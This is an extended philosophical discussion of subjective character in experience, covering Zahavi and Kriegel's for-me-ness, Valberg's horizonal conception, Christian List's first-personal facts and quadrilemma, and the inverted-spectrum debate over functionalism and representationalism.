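### Hume, Dretske and the knock at the door

David Hume wrote in 1740 that when he looked into himself, he always found some perception and could never observe anything else. If nobody can find a self in experience, it may seem that nobody can find for-me-ness either. The philosopher Jesse Prinz gives a modern version of the argument. He considers whether there is a special quale of the "I", an "I" quale made up of ordinary qualia, or no "I" quale at all, and he thinks there is none. He grants that people's goals, interests and histories affect everything they experience, but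 denies that they experience a self as the one having the experience.

Zahavi and Kriegel agree with Hume's observation but reply that Prinz has left out their own option, a feature of every experience that never occurs by itself. This answers Hume but makes the feature hard to detect. The refrigerator hum in Block's example becomes noticeable when it stops. If the strong thesis is true, however, for-me-ness never stops while a person is conscious, so no one can compare an experience that has it with one that lacks it.

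Zahavi and Kriegel compare conscious experience with states that are not conscious. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual parts of the brain, can respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. Such a person's brain might represent the colour and shape of a lemon just as a sighted person's does, but only the sighted person has the lemon *presented to* her. Zahavi and Kriegel can therefore accept a modest form of transparency, on which everything that visual experience presents is out in the world, and add that the presenting is also an aspect of experience.

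Fred Dretske drew a more drastic conclusion from transparency. A *zombie* is an imaginary being that is physically just like a conscious person but has no experiences. Dretske argued in 2003, as Zahavi and Kriegel report, that everything a person is aware of, such as a red, round tomato, would be the same if she were a zombie. Through introspection she learns what she is aware of, but not *that* she is aware of it. Dretske concluded that she has no direct way of knowing that she is not a zombie, and that her conviction that she is not one probably rests on a confusion.

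Zahavi and Kriegel find this incredible and treat it as a reason to accept for-me-ness. A person can tell whether she is just looking at a lemon or also examining her experience of it, even though the lemon is the same in both cases. If she can tell even when she is just looking, some of her knowledge of her own mind must come before any introspection.

Dretske's question is a good one because no quality of the tomato could be the answer. Sense-data would not help either, since being aware of an inner red patch is different from knowing that one is aware of it. But we need not accept a constant felt ingredient to answer the question. Tye, who also thinks experience is transparent, says that someone who attends to her experience becomes aware that she is having one. She could know this fact about herself directly, even if experience has no special feature that indicates it.

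Another argument for for-me-ness starts from how easily people report what they are experiencing. If someone interrupts a reader and asks what she is doing, her answer does not surprise her, perhaps because she was aware of her reading all along. The philosopher Joseph Schear objects that she could say just as promptly that the world is more than five minutes old, though she was surely not conscious of that all along. Zahavi and Kriegel reply with the example of a knock at the door. The knock may surprise her, but it does not surprise her further that she is hearing it, even though the experience has only just begun and she has had no time to learn about it in some other way.

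Schear offers a simpler explanation, that people have a capacity to think about themselves which they can use at any moment. Zahavi and Kriegel answer that a capacity must depend on something, as a vase's fragility depends on its thin glass, and they propose for-me-ness. They also point out that some animals seem to be conscious without being able to think about themselves. This is a fair point, but animals do not give the prompt reports that Schear set out to explain. The human capacity might also depend on something in the brain that nobody feels, rather than on for-me-ness.

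### Whose experience, and what more?

"For me" may indicate only whose experience it is. Zahavi and Kriegel describe this deflationary reading by comparing experience with horse-riding. Experiencing requires a subject, as riding requires a horse, but neither fact is itself felt. Howell and Thompson (2016), in *Phenomenally Mine*, make the same point by comparing a woman's experiences with the activity in her liver. Both are hers. There is something it is like to have the experiences but not the liver activity, yet it does not follow that the experiences' being hers adds anything to how they feel.

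Howell and Thompson require a felt "me-ness" to contribute something to phenomenal character and to present or refer to the self in some way. The first condition excludes things that merely make experience possible. For example, there would be no experience if Planck's constant, a basic quantity in physics, were very different, but people don't feel that constant. Howell and Thompson also compare "me" with "now". A person who examines an experience can always tell that it is happening now without a feeling of nowness, and perhaps she can also tell that it is hers without a feeling of me-ness. They suggest that a tennis player returning a serve might have no such feeling until she thinks about the shot afterwards.

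Zahavi and Kriegel would reject the condition that the self must be presented, because they say that for-me-ness concerns how things are experienced and is not itself an object of experience. Guillot's analysis helps to explain why the two sides disagree. Guillot finds that philosophers use "subjective character" and its many synonyms for three different kinds of awareness:

| Notion | What the subject is aware of | The buyer looking at the tomato |
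|---|---|---|
| For-me-ness | Her experience | She is aware of her seeing in a way that no one else is |
| Me-ness | Herself | She is aware of herself as she looks |
| Mineness | The fact that the experience is hers | She is aware of the seeing as her own |

The three notions differ in logical form. Let *s* be a subject and *x* one of her experiences. For-me-ness is a relation between *s* and *x*, me-ness is a relation of *s* to herself, and mineness is a relation between *s* and the fact that *x* is for *s*.

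Philosophers often move from for-me-ness to the other two without argument. Guillot objects that when a table is present to someone, this makes her aware of the table but does not by itself make her aware of herself. Her experience could be present to her in the same way, since the person to whom something appears need not be among the things that appear. The reverse inference is doubtful too. A pianist may be aware of her fingers, her feet on the pedals and her breathing the whole time she plays. Someone who believes in transparency could accept that she is always aware of herself in this way but deny that she is aware of her experience at all.

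One way to close the gap is to say that the self is the experience or some feature of it. In a 2005 book, Zahavi identified the most basic kind of self with the way experiences are given to their subject. If that is right, to be aware of the experience is to be aware of the self. But Guillot points out that identifying the self with an experience does not fit how people talk about themselves. Someone who enjoyed a visit to Venice a year ago still exists, although the experience is over.

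The arguments about lemon and mint, blindsight and the knock at the door support at most for-me-ness. They don't show that a person feels the presence of a self in everything she experiences, which is what Howell and Thompson ask for. For-me-ness in Guillot's minimal sense is also hard to distinguish from an experience simply being conscious. Howell and Thompson complain that if the two are the same, the debate is only about words. Zahavi and Kriegel come close to accepting that they are the same when they say that for-me-ness is exactly as mysterious as phenomenal consciousness. A name for for-me-ness may still be useful, because a theory could explain the difference between seeing red and seeing green without explaining why either is like anything for anyone.

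### States that represent themselves

Levine's *Subjective Consciousness*, a review of Kriegel's book of that title, sets out the reasoning behind Kriegel's theory of what subjective character consists in. If an experience is for someone, she is aware of it. To be aware of something is to represent it, so a conscious experience is one that its subject represents. David Rosenthal had already argued that a separate, higher-order thought represents the experience. On Kriegel's theory, the experience represents itself, usually in the background. A person typing at a desk attends to the words on the screen and is dimly aware of some envelopes nearby, and Kriegel thinks she is dimly aware of her seeing in a similar way.

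It is hard to explain how a state could represent itself. Many philosophers who want a scientific account of representation explain it by causes, and states do not cause themselves. Kriegel therefore divides the experience into two parts. One represents the tomato. The other represents the first part directly and the whole experience indirectly, much as a picture of the front of a house represents the house. Levine replies that calling two states one state does not make them one. Kriegel says the brain binds the parts together, perhaps by synchronized firing, as it may bind a colour and a shape when someone sees a red square. But binding a colour and a shape produces a single representation of something red and square, and Levine cannot see what binding the two parts of the experience would produce.

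The theory also makes quality depend on self-representation. Suppose the buyer's visual system represents the tomato as red, but her experience represents itself as representing green. Kriegel's view implies that the tomato looks green to her. So although Kriegel carefully distinguishes subjective from qualitative character, he may end up using subjective character to explain qualitative character.

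### Consciousness as a horizon

Levine and Kriegel both take consciousness to be a state of a person and ask what is special about it. J. J. Valberg (2017), in *Transcendence*, thinks this starting point is mistaken, or at least captures only half of how people think about consciousness. He calls the idea that consciousness goes on in people the *phenomenal conception*. For example, someone who watches Valberg look at his hand may think of light striking his eyes, signals travelling to his brain and, finally, another event inside him, his visual experience of the hand.

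Valberg then considers how things are for him as he looks. His hand is present within his consciousness, but it makes no sense to say that the hand is present within an event in his head. "Consciousness" here means that within which the hand is present, and Valberg calls this way of understanding consciousness the *horizonal conception*. Valberg's horizon differs from Husserl's, which consists of the further views and uses that a perceiver expects of a thing.

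Valberg's other example is a flash of lightning. On the phenomenal conception there are two events, the flash in the sky and an awareness of it in someone's head. For Valberg there is one event, the flash, and the *fact* that it is present to someone. He accepts that brain events lead up to this, but denies that consciousness is a further, shadowy event at the end of them. He thinks philosophers believe in this further event because they confuse the horizon with something that happens.

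Valberg had developed the idea in *Dream, Death, and the Self*, first published in 2007, where he asks what the dream would be if all this were a dream. The answer, the horizon, would have to contain the whole world, including its space and time, yet be nothing in itself, so it cannot be anything that appears in the dream. At the stall, the tomato, the seller and the buyer's own hands all lie within the buyer's horizon, as does the buyer herself, considered as one human being among others. An inventory of the market would be complete without mentioning the horizon.

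Tartaglia (2017), in *Reply to J. J. Valberg*, accepts the distinction, which he learned as Valberg's student, but makes three criticisms of how Valberg uses it. One is that Valberg says brain activity causes consciousness, but also that consciousness is nothing apart from what is present within it, and Tartaglia thinks something physical cannot cause a nothing. He reports that Valberg sees the impossibility too and thinks philosophers must learn to live with it. They may not have to, because a cause can make something a fact without creating a further object, as opening a curtain makes it a fact that the audience can see the stage. But if brain activity likewise makes it a fact that the tomato is present to the buyer, one can still ask why it does so, and this is the hard problem again, now about a fact instead of an event.

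Tartaglia also argues that Valberg neglects the phenomenal conception. When someone hallucinates a tomato, something that is not part of the world seems to be present. Valberg calls such things internal objects and says there is nothing more to them than their presence. Tartaglia replies that this does not explain what they are. If they are not physical, Valberg has brought back the puzzling inner items his theory was meant to remove. This is the most damaging of the three criticisms, because the horizon was supposed to explain how there can be consciousness without special contents, and hallucinated tomatoes seem to be such contents.

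The remaining criticism concerns Valberg's claim that people are directly aware of the world, and that they find only the world when they attend honestly to their experience. Tartaglia describes looking out of a train window at night, when the passing landscape mixes with reflections of the carriage until he no longer knows what he is looking at. He thinks it more plausible that he is then aware of an experience with many causes than that he is directly aware of the world. But the landscape, the glass and the reflected carriage are all in the world, and a person can see them without being able to tell them apart.

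Tartaglia models his own solution on dreams. A dreamt market seems to fill all of space, but any reality it has lies in a sleeper outside it, whom no one could reach by walking through the market. He proposes that waking life is similar, and that the reality behind both experiences and the physical world transcends anything that appears to us. Valberg objects that no one could pick out an experience in such a reality, even to misdescribe it. Tartaglia agrees, and says that we can call transcendent reality only "something". His solution therefore requires us to accept a great deal in order to find a place for hallucinations.

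### A world for each subject

Valberg's facts of presence hold only from within someone's horizon. Christian List's *The many-worlds theory of consciousness* (2022) builds a formal theory on similar facts. List calls a fact *third-personal* if it is the same from every perspective. The fact that the tomato weighs 120 grams is third-personal. So is the fact that it is stock to the seller and supper to the buyer, since anyone at the market could state it. A *first-personal* fact holds from one subject's perspective. An example is the fact that I am seeing something red.

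A third-personal world, *w*, is a complete collection of third-personal facts. These facts don't determine which perspective is one's own, so List adds a *locus of subjectivity*, *p*, and defines a *first-personally centred world* as the ordered pair ⟨*w*, *p*⟩. If *p* is the buyer's perspective and *q* the seller's, then ⟨*w*, *p*⟩ and ⟨*w*, *q*⟩ contain the same stall, tomato and price, but differ in what is present and to whom. List holds that both worlds are equally real but that only one is present to each subject.

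Other philosophers had used pairs of a world and a centre to represent what people believe about their own location. Their centre can be as simple as the dot on a phone's map. List's has to contain much more, because it must fix everything the subject experiences. List's perspective is not itself a quale, but the qualities of the buyer's experience are among the things that *p* settles.

List's theory reverses the usual order of dependence between mind and matter. One set of facts *supervenes* on another if the first could not differ unless the second did, just as a dot-matrix picture could not differ unless some of its dots did. Physicalists think that facts about experience supervene on physical facts. In List's theory, each pair ⟨*w*, *p*⟩ fixes its *w*, while one *w* can belong to many pairs. The third-personal facts therefore supervene on the first-personally centred ones, but not the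 other way round. A scientific theory of consciousness then becomes a rule for which pairs are possible. For instance, the rule might allow a world to have a perspective centred on a waking human brain but not one centred on a fridge.

List tentatively proposes that this explains some things that a single world cannot. He suggests that the buyer's hunger and her view of the tomato belong together because they hold at the same centred world, and that she cannot inspect the seller's experiences because they hold at another. These explanations are thin, because saying that two experiences hold at the buyer's centred world is close to saying that both are hers, which is what needed explaining.

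### Four claims that cannot all be true

List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, argues that every alternative to his theory has a price as well. He lists four claims, each of them plausible at first sight:

- *First-person realism.* Each conscious subject has first-personal facts of their own.
- *Non-solipsism.* I am not the only conscious subject there is.
- *Non-fragmentation.* All the facts that hold in a world can hold together.
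- *One world.* There is a single world, which all subjects share.

Suppose the buyer and the seller are both conscious. According to first-person realism, there are first-personal facts for each of them. Let X be the buyer's complete experiential state at this moment, and Y the seller's. From the buyer's perspective, it is a fact that I am in state X, and from the seller's, it is a fact that I am in state Y. No one could be in both complete states at once, so there is no perspective from which both facts hold. Therefore, either one world contains facts that cannot hold together, or there is more than one world.

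The obvious objection is that the facts do not conflict. It is true from the buyer's perspective to say "I am in X" and true from the seller's to say "I am in Y", and these two statements are compatible. List agrees, but says that both statements are third-personal. Anybody could make them, and I cannot learn from them which of the two people I am. A first-person realist believes in the further fact that I am in X, beyond the fact that the buyer can truly say so.

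This reply shows how strong a claim first-person realism is. List supports it partly with Zahavi's remark that what an experience is like is always what it is like *for me*. But anyone can say that the buyer's experience is given to the buyer and the seller's to the seller. A person can accept that every experience has this for-me-ness and still deny that there are facts of the sort List needs.

Most philosophers of mind deny first-person realism, whether or not they say so. List argues that physicalists give it up, and so do standard dualists such as Chalmers, who believe in phenomenal properties in addition to physical ones. Both groups describe a single world and say which properties people have in it. According to List, such a description leaves out the fact that one of these people is me. Benj Hellie asks of the person called Hellie, "why is it me?" He calls this the vertiginous question,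 and a full account of who feels what does not answer it.

Caspar Hare gives up non-solipsism. In his *egocentric presentism*, only one subject's experiences are present. Another person can be in pain in the sense that he winces and complains, but Hare writes of the two pains, "Mine is present and his is absent". Hare admits it is amazing that, on his view, generations of creatures lived and died with nothing present until he was born. List finds the view coherent but lonely and morally troubling. The view also singles out, for no apparent reason, one person from billions who are much like him.

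Kit Fine has described, without endorsing, a view that gives up non-fragmentation, so that one reality contains facts that do not fit together. Lipman (2023), in *Subjective Facts about Consciousness*, develops an idea of this kind by comparing subjects with moments in time. A sunflower is straight at one moment and bent at a later one. While it is straight, it is simply straight, and it is a further fact that it is straight at that time. Lipman proposes that some things are likewise the case relative to one subject but not another. On this view, if liquorice is tasty from your standpoint, part of the world is that way relative to you, in addition to your experiencing it as tasty.

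On this account, being in pain is at least partly a matter of something being the case from one's own standpoint. Lipman writes @*s*(*p*) for "*p* is the case from the standpoint of *s*", where *p* can now be any claim. He leans towards the principle that if @*s*(*p*) is true, so is *p*. The principle prevents subjective facts from being mere appearances, but it also makes reality fragmented. If the liquorice is tasty from your standpoint and not tasty from mine, then it is tasty and it is also not tasty. Accepting this requires changing what philosophers and logicians mean by a world, since they ordinarily assume that if two things are both the case, they are the case together.

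List tentatively prefers to give up the claim that there is only one world, and admits that this is counterintuitive. It also seems to bring back the problem it was meant to solve. On his theory, many centred worlds are real and each is present to its own subject. That is true from every perspective, so I cannot learn from it which of those worlds is mine. List can say that the answer is a fact in my centred world. But a dualist is equally entitled to say that the answer is true when I give it, and she needs only one world.

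### If science explained every quality

Suppose neuroscientists explain, from brain processes alone, why the buyer's experience has its exact red quality, and do the same for every other quality. If Kriegel's determinable model is right, a complete explanation would also cover subjective character, just as a full explanation of why a scarf is scarlet also explains why it is red. But an explanation of only the difference between seeing red and seeing green would leave subjective character out.

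List's argument would be unaffected even by the complete explanation. List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, sets it out as follows:

1. Some facts about experience are first-personal.
2. Physical facts are third-personal.
3. First-personal facts do not supervene on third-personal ones.
4. So some facts about experience do not supervene on physical facts.

Unlike Jackson's Mary, who does not know what red is like, the subject of List's argument can know what everything is like for everyone. Nagel had made the point in 1965, arguing that someone could describe the whole world without using words such as "I", including all of Thomas Nagel's thoughts and sensations, and still not have said "I am Thomas Nagel". Adding non-physical qualia to the description would not help, because the describer would only have added that Nagel has those qualia. List therefore thinks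 the argument, which is about perspective rather than quality, counts against dualism as well as physicalism.

The standard reply is that the argument rests only on how words such as "I" work. When List says "I am in Munich", he states the same fact that others state by saying "Christian List is in Munich". The word "I" gives him a special way to refer to himself without introducing a special fact. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every third-personal truth about their world, though neither knows which god he is. On this reply, neither god has missed any truth about their world, but each lacks a way of applying what he knows to himself, much as John in Amsterdam did when he forgot that he was John.

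List answers that a description of reality without first-personal facts leaves out something undeniable about the world as each of us finds it. He cites Chalmers, who accepts that "I am David Chalmers" may state a basic fact of its own. But Chalmers also calls such facts "thin" compared with facts about consciousness, and admitting them would require a much smaller change to his picture of the world. List thinks that being conscious is itself a very rich case of what "I" and "here" express, and that first-personal facts require a perspective that someone actually occupies.

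A phone gives some reason to doubt this. It may store a complete map of the market and still need its own position to place the dot. The dot does not stand for an extra stall, and nobody concludes that the phone has a world of its own. List could say that no one occupies the phone's position. But then "occupies" must mean that a conscious subject is there, so the buyer differs from the phone because she is conscious, not because she needs a word like "I". The reply about words therefore seems right about which person I am, but it does not explain why anything is present to the buyer at all. The imagined neuroscientists would have had to explain that before they could claim to have explained her experience of red.

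## Whether the same object could look different to two people who behave alike

A full explanation of the buyer's experience would have to cover both why anything is present to her at all and why the tomato looks the way it does to her. Suppose another buyer beside her has the same shopping list, knowledge of the market and colour words. Both call the tomato red and can spot the ripe ones at a glance. It still seems possible that the tomato looks to one of them the way a lime looks to the other. If this is possible, felt quality can vary while the object, the buyers' behaviour and, apparently, the world each of them lives in stay the same.

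### Violets and marigolds

In 1689, John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa, because their sense organs differ. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and they would tell the flowers apart equally reliably. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference, since one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body to see what appears there. He used the case to argue that neither man's ideas would be false.

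Locke believed that people's ideas of colour are nearly always alike, but he declined to give his reasons. Nicolas Malebranche, who had discussed similar cases fifteen years earlier, thought that few people have exactly the same sensation of red, yellow or blue.

Philosophers now call this the inverted spectrum, which is a misleading name. Turning the spectrum end to end would exchange red with violet and leave green where it was, and many purples do not occur in the spectrum at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the swap on a circle of hues instead. Red, yellow, green and blue stand at equal distances around it. These four are *unique* hues, because each has a shade that does not look like a mixture of other hues. Orange, by contrast, looks both reddish and yellowish. If red is at 0°, yellow at 90°, green at 180° and blue at 270°, the function that sends each hue *h* to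 its opposite is

*I*(*h*) = *h* + 180°,

with 360° subtracted whenever the result reaches a full turn.

Suppose a bowl holds strawberries, a banana, an orange and some limes. The function sends the red of the strawberries to green and the yellow of the banana to blue. It sends the hue of the orange, at about 45°, to a bluish green at 225°, and the somewhat yellowish green of the limes to a bluish red. In a second bowl, the fruits look to have these new hues. The literature calls the two perceivers Nonvert and Invert. In the simplest version of the story, Invert's experience of looking at the first bowl is exactly like the experience Nonvert would have looking at the second.

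The half-turn matters because a turn of only 45° would be detectable from Invert's descriptions. Her experience of the strawberries would be like Nonvert's experience of the orange, so she would find the purest reds slightly yellowish and describe them that way.

For now, it is safer to say that strawberries look to Invert the way cucumbers look to Nonvert than to say that they look green to her. Whether they look green to her is part of the later dispute about which of the two people is right.

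### The problem of purple

The swap can go unnoticed only if it preserves every relation among the colours. Sundström (2002), in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion*, describes sceptics as insisting that the two people's experiences must differ in their intrinsic qualities but have the same structure. If *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how different two colours look, a swap *f* must satisfy *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) = *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair, which means the space of colours must be symmetrical under the swap.

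Human colour space is not symmetrical under *I*. Colours vary in lightness and saturation (how vivid they are) as well as hue, and the most vivid yellows are much lighter than the most vivid blues. Invert has the blue quality when she looks at lemons and the yellow quality when she looks at blueberries. If she is otherwise like other people, she will judge that the most vivid things she calls "blue" are lighter than the most vivid things she calls "yellow", while everyone around her will say the reverse.

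Purple causes another difficulty. People can tell apart more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, and *I* sends the longer stretch to the shorter one. Suppose there are twenty distinguishable shades in the longer stretch and ten in the shorter. Then *I* must send some pairs of different shades to a single shade, and Invert will see no difference between two plums that Nonvert can easily tell apart.

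The vision scientist Stephen Palmer proposed three swaps that avoid the trouble with yellow. Each reverses one or more of the red-green, blue-yellow and black-white axes. The table shows roughly how things would look to someone with each inversion, described in Nonvert's terms.

| Axes reversed | A ripe tomato | A banana | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–green | Green | Yellow | White |
| Blue–yellow and black–white | Red | Dark blue | Black |
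| All three | Green | Dark blue | Black |

Reversing light and dark along with blue and yellow turns a light, vivid yellow into a dark, vivid blue, which fits because vivid blues are dark. But purple is still a problem. The Munsell system, which spaces colours by how different they look, places red, yellow, green, blue and purple 72° apart around a circle. Red and blue are therefore 144° apart by way of purple, while red and yellow, yellow and green, and green and blue are only 72° apart. Each of Palmer's swaps maps the 144° between red and blue onto one of these 72° intervals.

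Other asymmetries concern how colours fall into groups. Dark yellow is brown, which looks like a different colour from yellow, but dark blue is still blue. To someone with the blue–yellow and black–white inversion, a banana would look dark blue and a bar of chocolate light blue, and she might wonder why other people treat brown as a colour of its own. Pale bluish red is pink, which looks unlike vivid bluish red, whereas pale greenish yellow looks much like vivid greenish yellow. Red also seems warm and blue cool, perhaps for reasons other than learned associations with fire and water.

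Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, reports a further objection from Justin Broackes. Palmer thought vivid reds and greens are close enough in lightness for a red–green swap to work. Broackes thinks they differ too much, so black and white would have to be swapped too, and he thinks people would detect that.

These arguments make it very unlikely that a person with otherwise normal human vision could have a perfectly undetectable inversion, but they do not show that nobody has an inversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* point out that "detectable" here means detectable in principle, and that the differences might be extremely subtle. Someone who confused a few purples and made unusual judgments about brown could go a lifetime without arousing suspicion.

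### Creatures with simpler colours

Philosophers who need a perfect inversion have looked beyond normal human vision. Sydney Shoemaker suggested people who see only black, white and greys. Their colours lie on a single line, which can apparently be reversed without changing the distances between shades. Block appeals, as he does for Inverted Earth, to creatures much like us but without the asymmetries in our colour vision. For instance, perhaps human genes incline people to have a separate word for light red but not for light green, and other creatures could find it natural to name both.

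Block's suggestion is a fair reply to any theory of what colour experience is. If such creatures are possible and their qualities could be swapped without any functional difference, it would be odd to hold that human experiences are functional states and theirs are not. The theory would escape the objection in the human case only because human colour space happens to be irregular.

David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon deny that there could be such creatures. They hold that "every possible quality space must be asymmetrical" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and they use this claim in *Color and the Inverted Spectrum* (Kalderon and Hilbert 2000) to argue that every possible version of the inverted-spectrum argument is unsound. Shoemaker describes them as holding that a colour's similarities to other colours make it the colour it is. That would explain why they rule out symmetrical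 spaces. In a symmetrical space, a colour and its opposite have exactly matching places in the pattern of similarities. If a colour is nothing more than its place in that pattern, the two would be one colour, and there would be nothing to swap.

But distinct things can have matching places in a pattern. Each corner of an equilateral triangle is related to the other two in the same way, yet the triangle still has three corners. Someone who believes in qualia will say that black and white are likewise two qualities, even if black's relations to the greys mirror white's. You can rule this out only if you already assume that a quality consists of its relations, which is the assumption the inverted spectrum was meant to test.

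Hoffman's *The scrambling theorem*, by contrast, treats symmetry as irrelevant. It proves that any one-to-one rearrangement of colour experiences is logically possible, however irregular the colour space, and concludes that experiences are not identical with functional relations. But logical possibility is a weak standard. A person might, without contradiction, experience brown where others experience pale blue and still sort things as they do. It is less clear that a colour could keep its felt quality while its felt similarities to all the other colours changed, because looking more like orange than like sky blue seems to be part of how brown looks.

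### Swapped pigments

Inversion may not be wholly imaginary. Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal Vision*, drew philosophers' attention to a prediction that had lain in the scientific literature on inherited colour blindness. The retina has three types of cone, the cells responsible for colour vision, which she labels B, G and R. Each type normally contains its own light-sensitive pigment. If *b*, *g* and *r* are the average levels of stimulation of the three types in some area of the retina, a simple model says that two channels carry the following information to the brain:

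*C*₁ = *r* − *g*

*C*₂ = *g* + *r* − *b*

The thing looks reddish when *C*₁ is positive and greenish when *C*₁ is negative. It looks yellowish when *C*₂ is positive and bluish when *C*₂ is negative. A channel at zero contributes neither of its colours.

In the most common account of red-green blindness, the G-cones and R-cones contain the same pigment. They therefore respond equally to any light, so *C*₁ is always zero and nothing looks reddish or greenish. Some people have the G pigment in both types of cone, and others have the R pigment in both. Different genes cause the two errors. A man who inherited both genes would have the R pigment in his G-cones and the G pigment in his R-cones.

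Suppose light from a tomato stimulates a normal person's cones at levels *b* = 1, *g* = 2 and *r* = 6. Then *C*₁ is 4 and *C*₂ is 7. In a man with the swapped pigments, the G-cones respond at 6 and the R-cones at 2, so *C*₁ is −4 while *C*₂ is still 7. His red–green channel responds as a normal person's would to a greenish object, and his yellow–blue channel is unaffected. He has always heard people call tomatoes red, so he calls them red too. Vision scientists call such people *pseudonormal*. In 1974 T. P. Piantanida estimated that they make up about 14 in every 10,000 males.

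Ross reports that no one has ever identified a pseudonormal person, so the estimate is not a count of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now considers it unlikely that the genetics of colour blindness produces real cases of inversion.

Nida-Rümelin's argument does not require that any pseudonormal people exist. She proposes that a philosophical theory should not call a hypothesis incoherent if vision scientists take it seriously. Some followers of Wittgenstein say that a tomato looks red to someone if the ordinary rules for using colour words allow us to say so, and those rules do not require us to examine the person's retina. On this view, a pseudonormal man sees red as others do, whatever his cones contain. But the scientists who predicted that such men exist said that their sensations of red and green would be reversed.

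The asymmetries matter here as well, because red and green sensations may affect other mental states differently, in innate ways that learning does not override. If they do, careful psychological experiments could identify a pseudonormal man; otherwise, only an examination of his retina could. Nida-Rümelin rightly treats this as a question for research.

One objection is that the case depends on how we label the cones. If we classify them by the pigment they contain, a pseudonormal man's R-cones are really G-cones and his G-cones are really R-cones, so his channels respond to tomatoes just as other people's do. Nida-Rümelin replies with the case of a man whose pigments change places in adulthood. Colour science predicts that he would report a dramatic change, but the relabelling implies that his colour experience has not changed, which is hard to believe. It also implies that the same brain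 state goes with a red sensation in one person and a green one in another, merely because different light caused it.

Ross thinks this last consequence is less absurd than it sounds. The biology supports the swap of pigments, but concluding that colours look different to the pseudonormal man also requires assuming that felt quality depends only on a person's internal physical state. Many representationalists reject that assumption, as Bain does for Norm and Len, whose different corneas put them in different brain states when they look at the same red cube. On the representationalist view, the pseudonormal man's unusual channel state has tracked red things all his life, so tomatoes look the same to him as to everyone else.

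Nida-Rümelin answered that colour science assumes that colour experience depends on internal states, and that the success of the science supports this assumption. In *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*, Ross (1999) notes that her case relies heavily on how vision scientists describe pseudonormal vision. Their measurements would be the same if they described it differently, so I think Ross is right that the science does not settle this point. The case of the adult whose pigments change is good evidence that a sudden swap would alter how things look, but weaker evidence about someone who has never seen any other way.

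### The argument against functionalism

Block and Jerry Fodor first used inversion against functionalism in 1972. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionalist reply 1*, gives the general method: describe two people who share every property of some kind, show that their experiences could still feel different, and conclude that properties of that kind do not fix how experience feels. For functionalism, the argument runs:

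1. If functionalism is true, any two people whose mental states have the same functional roles must be mentally alike.
2. Invert and Nonvert could be functionally alike while both look at a ripe tomato, although it has a different felt quality for each.
3. A difference in felt quality is a mental difference.
4. So functionalism is false.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Matching behaviour does not establish that premise, because functional roles include the causal relations among inner states. Two pocket calculators can give the same answers by different steps, and a functionalist can likewise accept that two people behave alike but differ inside. Also, no one has written out a complete functional theory of seeing red to check the case against.

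Block and Fodor pointed out that the story is coherent, but a coherent story may describe something impossible. Someone who knew no chemistry could coherently describe gold with a different atomic number, though gold could not have one. And if coherence were enough to refute functionalism, zombies would refute it more simply, since a functional duplicate with no experience is as easy to describe. Shoemaker is unusual in accepting that inversion is possible but denying that zombies are.

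In more recent work Block supports the premise by asking the reader to imagine going through an inversion, in four stages that Ross sets out:

- You have normal colour vision.
- Surgeons switch red and green in your visual system. Strawberries now look to you as limes used to.
- Over several decades you learn to call strawberries red again, at first with effort and then without. You still remember that they used to look different.
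- Amnesia removes that memory. You now think, talk and act about colours as you did before the operation.

If strawberries still look to you as limes once did, your first and last states have the same functional role but different qualities. The start of the story is persuasive, because a sudden inversion would be obvious to you. The end is much less persuasive, because the years of adjustment might have restored the old quality or altered your memory of it, as with Chase's crossed taste connections. Block devised Inverted Earth partly to avoid these doubts.

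Austen Clark explains the similarities among colour experiences by causal relations inside the head, and hopes to explain the qualities themselves in the same way. Critics reply that this explains the pattern of similarities but not the individual qualities, because a symmetrical pattern would stay the same if red and green were exchanged. Shoemaker accepts the criticism and, like some other functionalists, has retreated to a smaller claim. He thinks that functional roles fix which experiences resemble which, while each particular quality is a state of the brain.

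Ross describes a sequel that also threatens Shoemaker's compromise. Years after the operation, your surgeon finds that your brain has undone the rewiring by itself, yet you insist that strawberries still look the way limes used to. If that could happen, the quality is not a state of the brain either. I find this version weak because your surgeon would have excellent evidence that your vision was back to normal, while you would be relying on an old memory. It would be more sensible to doubt the memory. People who believe that inversion is possible without a difference in the brain usually believe it because they already reject physicalism.

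Joseph Levine, a physicalist, draws a more cautious conclusion. He notes that we can imagine the brain process for seeing red going with the quality of green as easily as with the quality of red. He argues that we should not be able to imagine this if science had explained why the process feels as it does. His argument requires only that we can imagine the inversion, which he does not think is possible. It therefore supports the claim that there is a gap in our explanations, not that the quality is non-physical.

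### Who is right about the tomato

An inversion would also threaten representationalism, and here it need not be undetectable. Invert may fail some laboratory test of purples. What matters is whether she and Nonvert both see the tomato's colour correctly. The argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has these steps:

1. Neither Invert nor Nonvert misperceives the tomato's colour.
2. The tomato is red and no other colour.
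3. So it looks the same colour, red, to both of them.
4. If representationalism is true, the difference in felt quality comes from a difference in the colours that their experiences represent the tomato as having.
5. So representationalism is false.

Block accepts the conclusion and explains the difference by mental paint. Philosophers who reject it have found fault with every stage of the argument.

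| Answer | What it rejects | What it implies about the tomato |
|---|---|---|
| One perceiver errs | Step 1 | It is red, and one of them sees it wrongly |
| Several colours at once | Step 2 | It has one colour that Nonvert sees and another that Invert sees |
| Colour is relative | The move to step 3 | It is red for Nonvert and green for Invert |
| Appearance properties | Step 4 | It is red, and also has a different further property for each to see |
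| Ways of presenting | Step 4 | It is red, and each sees that same red in a different way |

David Armstrong gave the simplest answer, that either Invert or Nonvert is wrong. He held that objects have their colours independently of minds, so even if half of humanity were inverted, one half would be misperceiving. This seems arbitrary, because Invert finds fruit as well as Nonvert does, her experiences have had steady causes since birth, and she uses the word "red" correctly. Speaks replies that these similarities prove little, since two people can be equally well placed to judge something even when only one of them is right.

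That is true in general, but there is usually some way to find out who is wrong. If two people disagree about whether a plate is round, they can measure it. But measuring the light the tomato reflects would give the same result whichever of them was right about its colour. And if Invert is the one who is wrong, she is also wrong whenever she says that the tomato looks red to her, which Michael Tye is willing to accept. Armstrong's answer is consistent, but it implies a fact about colour that nobody could discover.

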